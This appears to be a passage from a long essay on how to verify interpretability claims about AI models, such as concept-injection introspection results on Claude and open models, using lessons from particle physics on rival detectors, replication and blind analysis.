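A different researcher tested 14 open models and argues that two ordinary effects explain the reports. In the "entropy" effect, an injection makes the model less certain of its answer, so a confident "no" moves towards "yes". In the "leakage" effect, the injected vector is still active while the model writes and makes the concept's name a likely next word. Together, these effects could produce "yes, it's about bread" without any introspection.

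This argument also exposes a weakness in Lindsey's control questions. Let $d$ be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". If these are the only two answers, then

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Raising $d$ from −10 to −5 increases the probability of "yes" from about 0.005% to 0.7%, which nobody would notice in a small sample. Raising it from −2 to 3 increases the probability from 12% to 95%. An injection could therefore raise $d$ by the same amount on both questions but change the answer to only one of them.

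When the researcher compared the scores themselves, the injection shifted scores on the detection question no more than on the factual questions on average, although individual models showed large differences in both directions. In a "mismatch" test, the researcher asked about one concept while injecting another. Injecting the concept named in the question did not raise the score for "yes" significantly more than injecting a different one in any of the 14 models.

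Leakage convincingly explains correct naming in experiments where the injection stays on, but not the results of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who had turned the injection off. The mismatch result is also what one would expect if Lederman and Mahowald are right that models detect a disturbance but not its content. It is evidence against the idea that these models read their own thoughts, but weaker evidence against the idea that they notice interference.

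In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original task with Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B. They also ran trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. The models frequently reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when given a separate option for a manipulated prompt, they could not tell an odd prompt from an injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be sensitive to irregularity in general.

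Part of this dispute is about the word "introspection". Lindsey suggests an anomaly detector as one possible mechanism, and a model can meet the definition by registering only that a thought is unusual. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own states as such, which a simple anomaly detector would not provide. The rest of the dispute is factual, and sometimes concerns the same model. Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection, whereas Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got 79% to 94% accuracy from it once the prompt included any of their documents. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the results on models' privileged access to their own states "mixed".

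### What the open models reveal about Claude

None of these experiments shows whether Lindsey was right about Claude. Let $H$ be the claim about Claude and $E$ a result on an open model. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

A result on an open model should change anyone's mind about Claude only if its likelihood depends heavily on whether the claim about Claude is true. A failure on Llama doesn't meet that standard, because the layer, the prompt or Meta's training could easily cause it even if Claude introspects perfectly well. A success on Qwen makes the claim more plausible by showing that a language model can do something similar. But Qwen could have the ability even if Claude does not, or could pass the test for a different reason.

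A better-matched surrogate would help, but outsiders don't know what to match. Anthropic does not disclose Opus's size or its post-training, which Macar and colleagues' results suggest is decisive. The best layer also differs between the models, at about two-thirds of the way through Claude and a quarter of the way through Llama.

Criticism of the test applies to Claude much more readily than results from open models do. If Llama 3.1 70B can pass Lindsey's test while confusing an injection with a strange prompt, then passing is not enough to show that any model, including Claude, can recognize an injection. Lindsey's evidence is therefore weaker than it looked in 2025. Claude might still pass the harder test, but for now only Anthropic can run it.

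### Measuring how well one model stands in for another

Findings on introspection might be unusually inconsistent. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (June 2026, revised November), Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta examined how closely models resemble each other on much simpler tasks. They compared 11 models from four families: Llama and Qwen, which are mostly open, and GPT and Gemini, which they could reach only through an API.

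One of their tests used BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. For each question $x$, they measured how strongly a model preferred one answer. They then removed each sentence $i$ in turn and measured how much the preference changed:

$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false}), \qquad \Delta\ell_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x \text{ without sentence } i)$$

Two models with similar values of $\ell$ agree on the answers. If their values of $\Delta\ell_i$ are similar, they rely on the same sentences, and in this limited sense they agree on the reasons. Chlenski and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement by the squared correlation $r^2$, which is 0 for unrelated values and 1 for perfectly correlated ones. The table gives the median $r^2$ over pairs of models.

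| BoolQ questions included | Agreement on answers | Agreement on reasons |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Only those whose answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Only those whose answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Answer is "true" and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Answer is "false" and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The top row suggests that models often agree on the answer but not on the reasons. The other rows show that this gap comes partly from mixing the two kinds of question. Any two competent models lean towards "true" on one group and "false" on the other, so their answers correlate strongly even if their finer preferences have little in common. An earlier conference abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* made the stronger claim that agreement on predictions "substantially overstates" agreement on reasons.

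The agreement on reasons is still mediocre. When the researchers removed sentences, the median was 0.451, compared with 0.175 for randomly shuffled data and a ceiling of at least 0.913 based on repeated measurements of the same model. When they removed single words instead, the median fell to 0.168.

Attention patterns, which describe how much a model draws on each earlier token, were a misleading basis for comparing the open models. They were very similar across models, with a median agreement of 0.904, but a model's attention to a sentence was almost useless for predicting how much that sentence mattered to another model's answer (0.002). Chlenski and colleagues call this an "access-validity inversion" because a signal that requires full access to a model was a worse guide to another model's reasons than experiments that anyone can run through a suitable API. They did not test steering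 vectors or SAE features, which may transfer better.

Some explanations transfer well in favourable cases. On the third of the questions where a single sentence gave the strongest support for the answer, Qwen 2.5 14B picked GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time. Random guessing would be right 29% of the time, and counting shared words was right 63% of the time. On the remaining questions, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. An auditor could therefore use an open model selectively, for claims about which part of a text influenced an answer. A claim about introspection or evaluation awareness would need a separate test of how well the open model stands in for the closed one.

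Outsiders can't run even the simple version of that test on Claude. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out Claude and the GPT-5 family because those models' APIs do not return the probabilities of possible answers.

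## What do rival experiments in physics show about independence?

Particle physicists also depend on machines that nobody else can copy. A collider drives beams of particles into each other, and a detector around the collision point records what comes out. Only one collider in the world may be powerful enough to produce a given particle, so physicists have usually put at least two detectors on the same machine and had rival teams check each other's discoveries.

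### Two detectors on one machine

Since about 1980, detectors have been so expensive that a second one needs a good justification. Grannis and Montgomery (2023) argue in *Motivation for Two Detectors at a Particle Physics Collider* that a second detector is worth the money because any experiment sometimes produces wrong results. With only one detector, any particular result might be one of them.

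It would be cheaper to have two teams analyse the data from a single detector. Physicists planning a linear collider rejected this idea in the *ILC Reference Design Report Volume 4* (2007). They wrote that parallel analyses inside one collaboration had often failed to settle important results, whereas two collaborations would have separate data and different systematic errors. A systematic error pushes every measurement in the same direction, so collecting more data does not reduce it.

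The best-known pair of detectors is ATLAS and CMS, at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. More than 3,000 physicists work on each. Both detectors receive the same proton beams but measure the debris from collisions differently. ATLAS has huge ring-shaped magnets on the outside to measure muons, heavier relatives of the electron, while CMS has a single large, powerful magnet that also encloses the instruments for measuring energy. ATLAS measures the energy of electrons and photons in liquid argon, and CMS measures it in thousands of lead tungstate crystals. ATLAS tracks charged particles partly with thin straw-like tubes, whereas CMS uses only silicon.

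The variety is deliberate because physicists think two different technologies are a better investment than two copies of one, as Junk and Lyons explain in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2021). The teams' software differs too, according to *Electron Identification at CMS detector using LHC data* (2022). Grannis and Montgomery suggest that having separate teams may matter even more than having different hardware, because the teams find different solutions to the same calibration and analysis problems.

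ATLAS and CMS also kept their latest results from each other before they announced the Higgs boson on July 4, 2012. According to *When was the Higgs actually discovered?*, an article in the particle physics magazine Symmetry, the exceptions were the two teams' spokespersons, Joe Incandela of CMS and Fabiola Gianotti of ATLAS, and a handful of CERN's senior managers. This group met regularly to discuss both sets of results. Incandela told nobody else at CMS what ATLAS had found. CMS also blinded its analysis, meaning it settled its methods before looking at the data that mattered.

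The separation was not perfect. The teams had given updates in December 2011 and March 2012, so outsiders already knew both were seeing something. Symmetry's *Higgs-like particle* adds that physicists from the two groups mixed too often to keep the final results strictly secret. But each team recorded its own collisions with its own detector. As *Characterising the Higgs boson with ATLAS data from Run 2* (2024) recounts, each announced a new particle with a mass of about 125 GeV (a proton's is about 1 GeV). The evidence passed the field's threshold for a discovery, five standard deviations (5σ). Background alone would produce an excess that large only about once in 3.5 million tries.

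### When the second experiment disagrees

The Tevatron, a collider that ran at Fermilab in Illinois until 2011, also had two detectors, CDF and D0. In 2008 the D0 team reported observing the Ωb, a heavy relative of the proton, at a mass of 6,165 MeV (thousandths of a GeV), with an uncertainty of less than 20 MeV. A year later the CDF team found what seemed to be the same particle at 6,054 MeV, with an uncertainty of less than 10 MeV. A later measurement by LHCb, another experiment at the LHC, agreed with CDF's.

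The D0 team then analysed new data and found no significant signal. It never found a mistake in its original work, but it conceded that physicists should disregard the result. Reading the code would probably not have caught the error, since the people who knew the analysis best couldn't find it even when they had good reason to look. Grannis and Montgomery, who tell this story, were members of D0.

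In 2011 the CDF team reported a bump in its data at 144 GeV. The bump had a significance of a little over 3σ and might have been a new particle. The D0 team closely followed CDF's analysis procedure on its own data and saw no bump. D0 put the likelihood of such a particle at less than 1 in 100,000. Copying the procedure was useful because it left CDF's detector and data as the most likely sources of the difference.

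However, using different detectors can leave an independent team unable to check a rival's result. The D0 team once measured a difference between the numbers of positive and negative muon pairs that was 3.9σ away from the accepted theory's prediction. It had reversed the direction of its magnets to rule out false differences caused by the detector. CDF could not do the same, so its team could not confirm or refute the result, which Grannis and Montgomery describe as still unresolved.

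Rivals may also become less independent over time. Upgrades in the late 1990s gave D0 a central magnet like CDF's, which made the two detectors more alike. Grannis and Montgomery point out that analysis methods, once public, also spread from one team to the other. This improves both experiments, but it also makes them more likely to share a mistake.

### When experiments agree and are wrong

In 2015 both ATLAS and CMS saw more pairs of photons than expected at a combined mass of about 750 GeV. The excess inspired about 500 publications on a possible new particle (Fowlie 2021, *Comment on "Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results"*), but disappeared about six months later, when the teams analysed a larger dataset.

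This can happen without anyone making a mistake. LHC physicists run so many tests that some will find an excess by chance, and occasionally two teams will find one in the same place. The safeguards arguably worked, since the significance never exceeded 5σ and neither team announced a discovery, but Fowlie complains that physicists still wasted a great deal of effort. Using independent teams gives little protection against bad luck if both have too little data and search in many places. In interpretability, two teams that each try dozens of layers and injection strengths, with 50 trials at each, could have the same problem.

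A more worrying case is the Θ⁺, a proposed particle made of four quarks and an antiquark. In 2003 four experiments reported evidence for it at 4σ to 5σ, and six more reported supporting evidence over the next couple of years. Other experiments, many with far more data, found no sign of it. At least one team repeated its own earlier experiment with the same reaction and beam energy but many more events, and the signal did not reappear. Junk and Lyons think the Θ⁺ probably had more positive replications than any other false discovery of a particle.

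They list several possible reasons. The teams may have estimated the background poorly or used weak methods for calculating significance. They had chosen which events to keep, and where to look for the particle, without blinding themselves to the outcome. Some were probably also unlucky. Ten teams with different equipment can make the same kind of mistake if they all choose their methods while looking at the answer and know which answer the previous team got. (Physicists have since discovered real pentaquarks, but these are much heavier and contain different quarks.)

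### How much a shared cause matters

A simple calculation shows why ten confirmations can be worth so little. Suppose that a claim has a 30% chance of being true before anyone tests it, and that the test is positive for 80% of true claims (its power) and for 20% of false ones. I.e. the test is decent but far from perfect. These are round numbers for illustration, since nobody has measured them for interpretability. One positive result changes the odds to

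$$\frac{0.3}{0.7} \times \frac{0.8}{0.2} = \frac{12}{7}$$

which is a probability of 12/19, or 63%. A positive result from a second, fully independent test multiplies the odds by 4 again. They become 48 to 7, or 87%.

Now suppose that half of all false positives have a cause that both tests share, such as the same unreliable AI grader. Let $f$ be the false positive rate and $c$ the fraction of false positives with a shared cause. If the first result is a false positive, the chance that the second test repeats it is

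$$c + (1-c)f = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$$

The second positive result therefore multiplies the odds by only 0.8/0.6, or 4/3. This raises them from 12:7 to 16:7, a probability of about 70%. The second test has added seven percentage points, where an independent one would have added 24. Even if only a quarter of false positives had a shared cause, the probability would rise to only 77%.

More tests of the same kind don't help. If the same cause affects a third test as well, three positive results give a probability of about 68%, slightly lower than two positive results give. The probability falls because a shared flaw produces a positive result every time, while each test has a 20% chance of missing a real effect. A positive result from a third test with a different weakness would be much stronger evidence.

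Some evidence from biomedicine suggests that independence matters. *Centralized "big science" communities more likely generate non-replicable results* (2018) compared published claims with a large replication dataset. In one set of models, claims were more likely to replicate if the papers supporting them came from different people, used different methods or drew on different earlier work. Each kind of independence was associated with roughly six times the odds of replication per unit on the study's scale. In another set of models, none of the three associations was statistically significant, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

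### DAMA and the detectors built to test it

Sometimes there is no second detector, and outsiders have to build their own. Physicists think most of the matter in the galaxy is dark matter, which nobody has identified. As the Earth circles the Sun, its speed through this matter should peak around the beginning of June, so a detector should record slightly more collisions in summer than in winter. The DAMA team has looked for this yearly cycle in Italy's underground Gran Sasso laboratory, using sodium iodide crystals that give off light when a particle hits them.

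The DAMA team first reported a cycle in 1997. *Dark Matter Searches with Sodium Iodide Detectors* (Martinez, Maruyama and Sarsa, 2026) gives its significance across DAMA's successive detectors as 13.7σ, so chance can't explain it. But the same team collected all the data, at the same site and with the same kind of crystal. More than 20 years of measurements made the random error very small without removing any systematic error.

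Experiments with other materials found no dark matter, although some were far more sensitive. These results did not rule out DAMA's claim, because dark matter might interact with sodium or iodine in some unusual way. *DAMA/LIBRA and dark matter* (2025) explains that DAMA's interpretation remained open because nobody had excluded it using the same technology. Defenders of a finding about Claude could similarly argue that a null result on Llama does not refute it, because the models differ.

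Two other teams therefore built sodium iodide detectors, COSINE-100 in South Korea and ANAIS-112 in Spain. This was difficult, partly because DAMA's crystals are still among the purest that anyone has made. The table gives the size of the yearly cycle in the energy range from 1 to 6 keV, in counts per day per tonne of detector per keV. (A keV is a millionth of a GeV.)

| Experiment | Active mass | Size of the yearly cycle |
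|---|---|---|
| DAMA/LIBRA (second phase) | about 250 kg | 10.5 ± 1.1 |
| COSINE-100 | 61.3 kg | 1.7 ± 2.9 |
| ANAIS-112 | 112.5 kg | −0.4 ± 2.5 |
| COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112 combined | | 0.5 ± 1.9 |

Neither new detector saw a cycle. Carlin, Cho and colleagues calculated in *Combined Annual Modulation Dark Matter Search with COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112* (2025) that the combined result excludes DAMA's signal at 4.68σ in this range and at 3.53σ between 2 and 6 keV. The first figure is close to the usual threshold for a discovery, and it came 28 years after DAMA's first report. ANAIS-112 continued to collect data until January 2026. Martinez and colleagues put its final sensitivity at about 5σ, though *Hunting dark matter* (2026) reports that the published six-year result excludes the signal at 4σ.

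The DAMA team's main reply is that its crystals may respond differently. Sodium iodide gives off less light when a particle hits a nucleus than when an electron receives the same energy, and the team measured a much smaller loss of light than other groups have. If that measurement is right for DAMA's crystals, the same collision would appear at a lower energy in COSINE-100 than in DAMA.

Carlin, Cho and colleagues (2024) addressed this objection in *COSINE-100 Full Dataset Challenges the Annual Modulation Signal of DAMA/LIBRA* by testing the claim under its defenders' assumptions as well as their own, as a good rival should. They copied DAMA's method of calibrating energy, then repeated the search at the energies where DAMA's signal should appear if the crystals do differ. The disagreement was still above 3σ for collisions with sodium, and a cross-check that allowed for iodine gave 2.80σ.

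COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112 are not fully independent of each other either. One company, Alpha Spectra, grew the crystals for both from similar powders, and the detectors have similar designs. An unknown property of those crystals might hide a real signal in both. But the teams worked in different laboratories, modelled their backgrounds separately and normally used different statistical methods. Carlin and colleagues tried both methods on the combined data from the first three years and got almost the same result.

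The cause of DAMA's cycle is still unknown. One possible cause is the team's practice of subtracting the average rate for each period of about a year, which can create a false cycle if the background changes over time. The DAMA team answers that its periods begin in autumn, so the background would have to rise steadily to produce the cycle it sees.

### Four teams and one black hole

The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio dishes, had a different problem, because its one dataset was hard to obtain and could be analysed in many ways. The dishes observed the black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87 in April 2017, but captured only a small part of the information needed for a picture. Many images fit such data equally well, so the software selects among them using assumptions about what a plausible image looks like.

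Before the Event Horizon Telescope collaboration published the first image of a black hole in 2019, it split its imaging specialists into four teams, which worked for seven weeks without comparing images. Two teams mainly used an older method called CLEAN, and the other two used newer methods that search for a plausible image consistent with the data. All four found a ring of about the same size that was brighter at the bottom. The collaboration also ran its software on simulated observations of other shapes, including a disc with no hole, to check whether it would produce a ring when there wasn't one.

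This was good evidence that the ring did not depend on one person's choices. But all four teams belonged to the same collaboration and used the same observations, so a fault in the data could have misled them all. In 2022 Miyoshi, Kato and Makino, who were outside the collaboration, reanalysed the public data and found no ring. The collaboration rejected their analysis, and other outsiders did find a ring. Observations from 2018, made with an extra telescope in Greenland, later showed a ring of the same size. These observations could test for a problem specific to the 2017 data better than any further analysis of those data could.

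### Rival laboratories and rival teams

If OpenAI repeated Anthropic's concept-injection experiment on one of its own models, the work would resemble COSINE-100. OpenAI has full access to a frontier model, which academics lack, and it has no commercial reason to favor a competitor's result. Its researchers could write their own code and choose their own layers and graders.

But the comparison fails in an important way, because Claude and GPT are different models, while detectors in Italy and Korea measure the same phenomenon. Martinez and colleagues explain that if DAMA's signal comes from dark matter, the same cycle should appear anywhere on Earth. A negative result from OpenAI would be only weak evidence about Claude, as the null result on Llama was.

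The two rival experiments can show that dark matter probably doesn't cause DAMA's cycle, but to learn what does, somebody would probably have to examine DAMA's crystals, electronics and data. In this respect, a finding about Claude is more like a claim about DAMA's detector than a claim about dark matter.

Another laboratory could still test the method, and using a different model would help, because a weakness that appears in two unrelated models probably comes from the method.

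Separate teams working on the same weights would be more like the Event Horizon Telescope. To explain Opus 4.6's Russian replies, one team might use Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA), another might train a probe, and a third might remove features to see whether the reply language changed. If the teams independently reached the same explanation, that explanation would be much less likely to depend on one tool or one analyst's choices.

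These teams would have a large advantage over the astronomers, because a model can produce new activations for any prompt in seconds. Each team could design its own experiment and collect its own data, which is closer to what ATLAS and CMS do with the collisions from a single machine. This would cost far less than building a second detector, but the developer would have to allow it.

The teams could easily share a source of error, though. If Anthropic chose the prompts, recorded the activations and supplied the NLA, any fault in these would affect every team's results, just as a fault in Alpha Spectra's crystals would affect both COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112. At least one team should therefore use a tool the developer did not make, and each team should write its own prompts.

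The teams should also keep their results from each other until all have finished. A coordinator may need to see all the results earlier, for example to notice that one team has received the wrong version of the model. A few people at CERN had this kind of early access. CERN's managers no doubt hoped for a discovery, but they had little reason to prefer ATLAS's answer to CMS's. A developer's managers would have a strong reason to prefer the team that confirmed their safety claim, so the coordinator should come from outside the company.

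## How do physicists blind an analysis and decide when to unblind?

Separating rival teams stops them from copying each other, but each team can still steer its own analysis towards the answer it expects. Physicists guard against this by blinding the analysis, which means hiding the result, or the data that would reveal it, until they have settled every choice that could affect the result. The teams that reported the Θ⁺ made those choices while they could see the data.

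### Why analysts stop looking for mistakes

Most difficult measurements contain mistakes, and analysts have to decide when to stop looking for them. If the first result looks wrong, they recheck the calibration and the code and probably find something to fix, but if it looks right, they publish. A mistake that pushes the result towards the expected value is therefore more likely to survive than one that pushes it away, even if every correction is a real improvement.

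Klein and Roodman (2005) use the term "stopping bias" in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* for the tendency to stop looking for errors once a result is close to the expected value. They think it is probably the most common bias in their field. Their classic example is a set of four measurements of the speed of light between 1930 and 1940, which were about 17 km/s too low as a group although the physicists had used different techniques. A later review suggested that an investigator "continues to search until he gets a result close to the accepted value", and then stops.

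Klein and Roodman also collected just over 80 measurements of four quantities, such as the neutron's lifetime. They compared each measurement $x_i$ with a reference value $\mu_i$, in units of the error $\sigma_i$, and added up the squares:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \left(\frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

If the measurements differed from the reference values only by chance, the total would be a little over 80. It was 131 when the reference was the average published before each measurement, and 250 when it was the modern value. So the measurements were closer to what physicists believed at the time than to what they believe now. Klein and Roodman don't consider the effect striking. They had selected the measurements themselves, and physicists who use the same technique share its errors, which would produce the same pattern.

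Small choices can also add up to a false discovery. In a particle search, physicists discard most collisions with a series of cuts, which are thresholds that an event must pass. A range of thresholds often works equally well. Suppose that 2,500 background events fall where a new particle might appear, and that each of ten cuts should keep 90% of them. If the analysts watch the result while they set the thresholds, and each cut keeps just 1% more events than it should, the excess in standard deviations is

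$$\left(1.01^{10} - 1\right) \times \sqrt{2500 \times 0.9^{10}} \approx 3.1$$

This is a 3σ signal that no particle produced. Klein and Roodman concede that biasing every cut by 1% would take some effort or bad luck. But an interpretability researcher who watches the success rate while choosing the layer, injection strength and grader has much the same freedom to bias the result.

In *Blind analysis*, a comment in Nature, the psychologist MacCoun and the physicist Perlmutter (2015) argued that biologists and social scientists should also blind their analyses, but they also wrote that researchers still needed to test how well the various techniques work. The evidence that bias has distorted physics is circumstantial, so the case for blinding rests largely on how little effort it takes compared with the harm of a wrong result that stands for years.

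### A hidden offset

The simplest technique is to add a secret number $C$ to the result $x$, so that the analysts see only

$$x_{\text{hidden}} = x + C$$

They can still compare two halves of the data, or measure the effect of a correction, because $C$ cancels out of any difference. But they can't tell whether a correction has moved the result closer to the expected value. KTeV, an experiment on particles called kaons, also multiplied the result by a secret +1 or −1, which hid even the direction of each change. The team had to remove the secret sign early to finish estimating its errors, but kept the offset until a week before it announced the result.

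The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab hid its offset in a clock. A muon acts like a tiny spinning magnet, and the number $g$ relates the strength of the magnet to the spin. The simplest theory gives exactly 2, but short-lived "virtual" particles around the muon raise the value slightly. The experiment measured this excess as $a = (g-2)/2$. Muons circled a ring in a magnetic field $B$, and the direction of their spin turned slightly faster than their direction of travel. The difference between the two frequencies is

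$$\omega_a = a\,\frac{q}{m}\,B$$

where $q$ and $m$ are the muon's charge and mass. An earlier experiment at Brookhaven, a laboratory in New York, had found a value 2.4 parts per million (ppm) away from the theoretical prediction. Everyone at Fermilab therefore knew which answer would be exciting.

The detectors timed the muons' decays using a clock with a nominal frequency of 40 MHz. In March 2018, according to Fermilab's *Why is the Muon g-2 Experiment Shifting Time?*, two of the laboratory's scientists who were not in the collaboration set the clock to a frequency that only they knew. For the final dataset, the secret frequency was somewhere between 39.997 and 39.999 MHz, as Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*. Anyone who assumed 40 MHz would get

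$$\omega_{\text{apparent}} = \omega_a \times \frac{40\ \text{MHz}}{f_{\text{clock}}}$$

which is too high by an unknown amount between 25 and 75 ppm. The experiment's final uncertainty was only 0.127 ppm, so nobody could guess the offset well enough to steer the result. A thesis from the experiment, *Alignment of the straw tracking detectors for the Fermilab Muon g-2 experiment* (2020), describes how the organisers covered and locked the crate that held the clock. Fermilab scientists from outside the collaboration checked it every week.

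The clock affected every group's data in the same way, so it could not stop the groups from drifting towards each other's answers. Each group therefore had its own second offset. *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021) describes the method used for the first dataset. A group made up a phrase, and a standard program converted it into a number between about −24 and +24 ppm without displaying the number. The same phrase always gave the same number, so the group could repeat its analysis as often as it liked. This second offset relied more on good faith than the locked clock did, since a determined analyst could presumably have worked out the number.

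The collaboration removed the offsets in two stages. After the groups finished and reviewers examined their work, every group switched to the same secret offset. They could then compare results and investigate disagreements without knowing the true answer. For the final dataset, five teams followed this procedure, using four methods to reconstruct the decays. The collaboration removed the common offset and revealed the clock frequency only after deciding to publish.

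The team first unblinded a result in February 2021, when two leading members opened an envelope during a teleconference. According to Magnetics Magazine's *Game Changer*, the team saw at once that its result agreed with Brookhaven's. The University of Liverpool's *g-2 Experiment Poised for New Result* records that the members met in Liverpool in July 2023 and voted unanimously to unblind the second result. Miller, in *Physics at work*, reports that the first number on the screen drew gasps, but the final calculation matched the 2021 result. The third result, in June 2025, agreed with the first two. The uncertainty fell from 0.46 ppm in 2021 to 0.20 ppm in 2023 and 0.127 ppm in 2025.

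The three results came from the same ring, so a fault in the ring could have affected them all, but wishful thinking is a very unlikely explanation for their agreement. The comparison with theory held up less well, because blinding the measurement did not protect the prediction it was compared with. In 2023 the measurement looked like a discovery because it was about 5σ from the standard prediction, though Wright noted in *Mismatch with Standard-Model Predictions Reaches 5 Sigma* that theorists were still arguing about that prediction. By 2025 they had revised it substantially, and the measurement agreed closely with the new value, according to CERN Courier's *Fermilab's final word on muon g-2* (2025).

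### A hidden signal region

When physicists search for something rare, they hide the events themselves, because an offset is little use when the result may be a count of zero or one. Around 1990, the E791 experiment at Brookhaven searched for kaons that decay into a muon and an electron, which physicists did not expect to happen under the accepted theory. In a real decay of this kind, the two particles' combined mass would match the kaon's, and their combined momentum would point along the beam. On a plot of these two quantities, real decays would fall inside a small box.

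The E791 team hid everything inside the box and chose its cuts using events outside it. This method also uses the events outside to estimate how much background to expect inside. The team then opened the box, found it empty, and published an upper limit on how often the decay occurs.

A single event can matter a great deal here. Let $\mu$ be the average number of real decays that an experiment should record, and suppose there is no background. The 90% upper limit is the value of $\mu$ that would give so few events only 10% of the time:

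$$\text{no events: } e^{-\mu} = 0.1 \Rightarrow \mu \approx 2.3, \qquad \text{one event: } e^{-\mu}(1+\mu) = 0.1 \Rightarrow \mu \approx 3.9$$

An analyst who sees one event and then finds a reason to reject it tightens the limit by about 40%. Such reasons are easy to find because, as Klein and Roodman point out, nearly every event has something unusual about it.

The method works only if physicists know where the signal would be and can estimate the background without looking there. A search for a particle of unknown mass fails the first condition. One alternative is to develop the analysis on a small part of the data and apply it unchanged to the rest. In one early search, physicists at LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory, developed their analysis on 10% of the data and then discarded that part. Junk and Lyons think an analysis is fully blind only if the final result excludes the practice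 data. Klein and Roodman would insist on this only when the practice sample is more than about 30% of the data.

### A planted signal

Physicists can also let analysts see the data but secretly alter it. The collaboration at the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada, which measured neutrinos from the Sun by counting neutrons, had already published one result and didn't want it to influence the next. The collaboration let an unknown number of neutrons from another source into the data and removed an unknown 20% to 40% of all events, so analysts couldn't work out the result from the total count until the end. The second result was 4.90 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second, close to the first result of 5.09 million.

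LIGO and Virgo used a planted signal to test whether their scientists would recognize a discovery. LIGO's two detectors in the United States and Virgo's one in Italy search for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space from events such as collisions between black holes. In 2010 nobody had yet detected one directly. The analysts agreed that a few colleagues could secretly inject fake signals and record them in a sealed envelope. There might be several fakes or none, so the analysts could not assume that there was something to find.

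LIGO recounts how scientists analyzed a fake signal without knowing whether it was real. The strong signal appeared on September 16, 2010, and seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so they nicknamed it "Big Dog". They alerted several telescopes and spent months looking for instrumental faults. They calculated that noise alone would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery, an independent committee checked the work, and the members voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough. They learned that the signal was fake only on March 14, 2011, when they opened the envelope with 300 people in the room and 100 more on video.

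The analysts had found two black holes, but the envelope showed that the injection team had meant to simulate a black hole and a neutron star in a different part of the sky. Within hours, the scientists traced the difference to the injection team's old software, which contained an outdated model of the signal and a sign error for one detector. Once they allowed for these errors, the analysis gave the right answers. The people who plant a signal evidently need somebody to check their work too, which is difficult when very few people may know about it.

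A set of slides from LIGO (2017) described how the possibility of a fake signal affected the scientists. It gave those hoping for a Nobel Prize a reason to doubt the signal, while those who assumed it was fake and wanted to go to bed had to consider that it might be real.

Big Dog was an impressive test of the whole process, from the detectors to the final vote, but it was only one strong signal. If analysts find all $n$ of a set of similar planted signals, the 95% lower bound on their detection rate is

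$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is only 5% for one signal and 74% for ten. Planted signals also don't measure how often analysts find something that isn't there. Measuring that requires analysts to examine data without knowing that it contains no signal.

### Rules for unblinding

Once the analysts have seen the answer, they can't forget it, so they need to agree on the rules beforehand. The practices of these collaborations suggest a protocol with five steps:

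1. The analysts freeze the data selection, the corrections, the code and the method of estimating errors. If several groups are working on the same data, they also decide how to combine or present their results, as *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) recommends.
2. They complete a list of checks drawn up in advance. Different parts of the data should agree, reasonable changes to the method should make little difference, and simulated data should give the known answer. Separate groups should agree under a common offset.
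3. People other than the analysts approve the unblinding.
4. Everyone agrees to publish whatever emerges.
5. The keeper reveals the secret, and the team reports the result of the frozen analysis. It labels any later changes.

The second step deliberately leaves out agreement with earlier results. Roodman argues in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* that such agreement contains no real information about whether the analysts did the work correctly. For the third step, BaBar, a particle physics experiment in California, often left the decision to a wider group of analysts or an internal review committee. Muon g-2 required a unanimous vote. Giving every doubter a veto is a good way to bring out objections, but in a less trusting group one person could use it to suppress an unwelcome result.

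Physicists disagree about what a team may change after unblinding. Junk and Lyons say that if any step changes, the analysis is no longer fully blind. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* gives an unwritten rule that nothing should change unless people would think you stupid not to change it. Its example is a dark matter search in which the candidate events all turn out to have occurred at midnight between the first Saturday and Sunday of the month. Klein and Roodman would let a team correct a result it knows is wrong, provided that the paper explains which steps came after unblinding. MacCoun and Perlmutter would label these steps "post-blind".

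The best solution is probably to publish the results with and without the late correction, so readers can see how much it changed the answer and whether the change was in a convenient direction. A group at Irvine in California did something similar when it tested Newton's law of gravity. Someone outside the group kept the exact mass of one test weight secret until the analysis was complete. The group later improved its analysis but published the original result as well.

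Without a duty to publish, a team can unblind, dislike the answer and not report it. In one early case, a group claimed to have discovered free quarks, although physicists have otherwise found quarks only inside larger particles. The physicist Luis Alvarez noticed that the analysis involved several corrections and decisions about which data to accept, and suggested that the group repeat it blind. The group published nothing further on free quarks, so blinding apparently stopped a false claim but did not lead to a published correction.

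### What blinding cannot fix

Klein and Roodman stress that blinding solves only one problem, the influence of the experimenters' expectations. It does not correct a wrong assumption that everyone shares. All five g-2 teams used data from the same detectors, and none of the layers of blinding would have revealed a fault in those detectors. Similarly, if DAMA's yearly cycle comes from the way the team subtracts its background, a blind analysis using the same subtraction would have found the same cycle.

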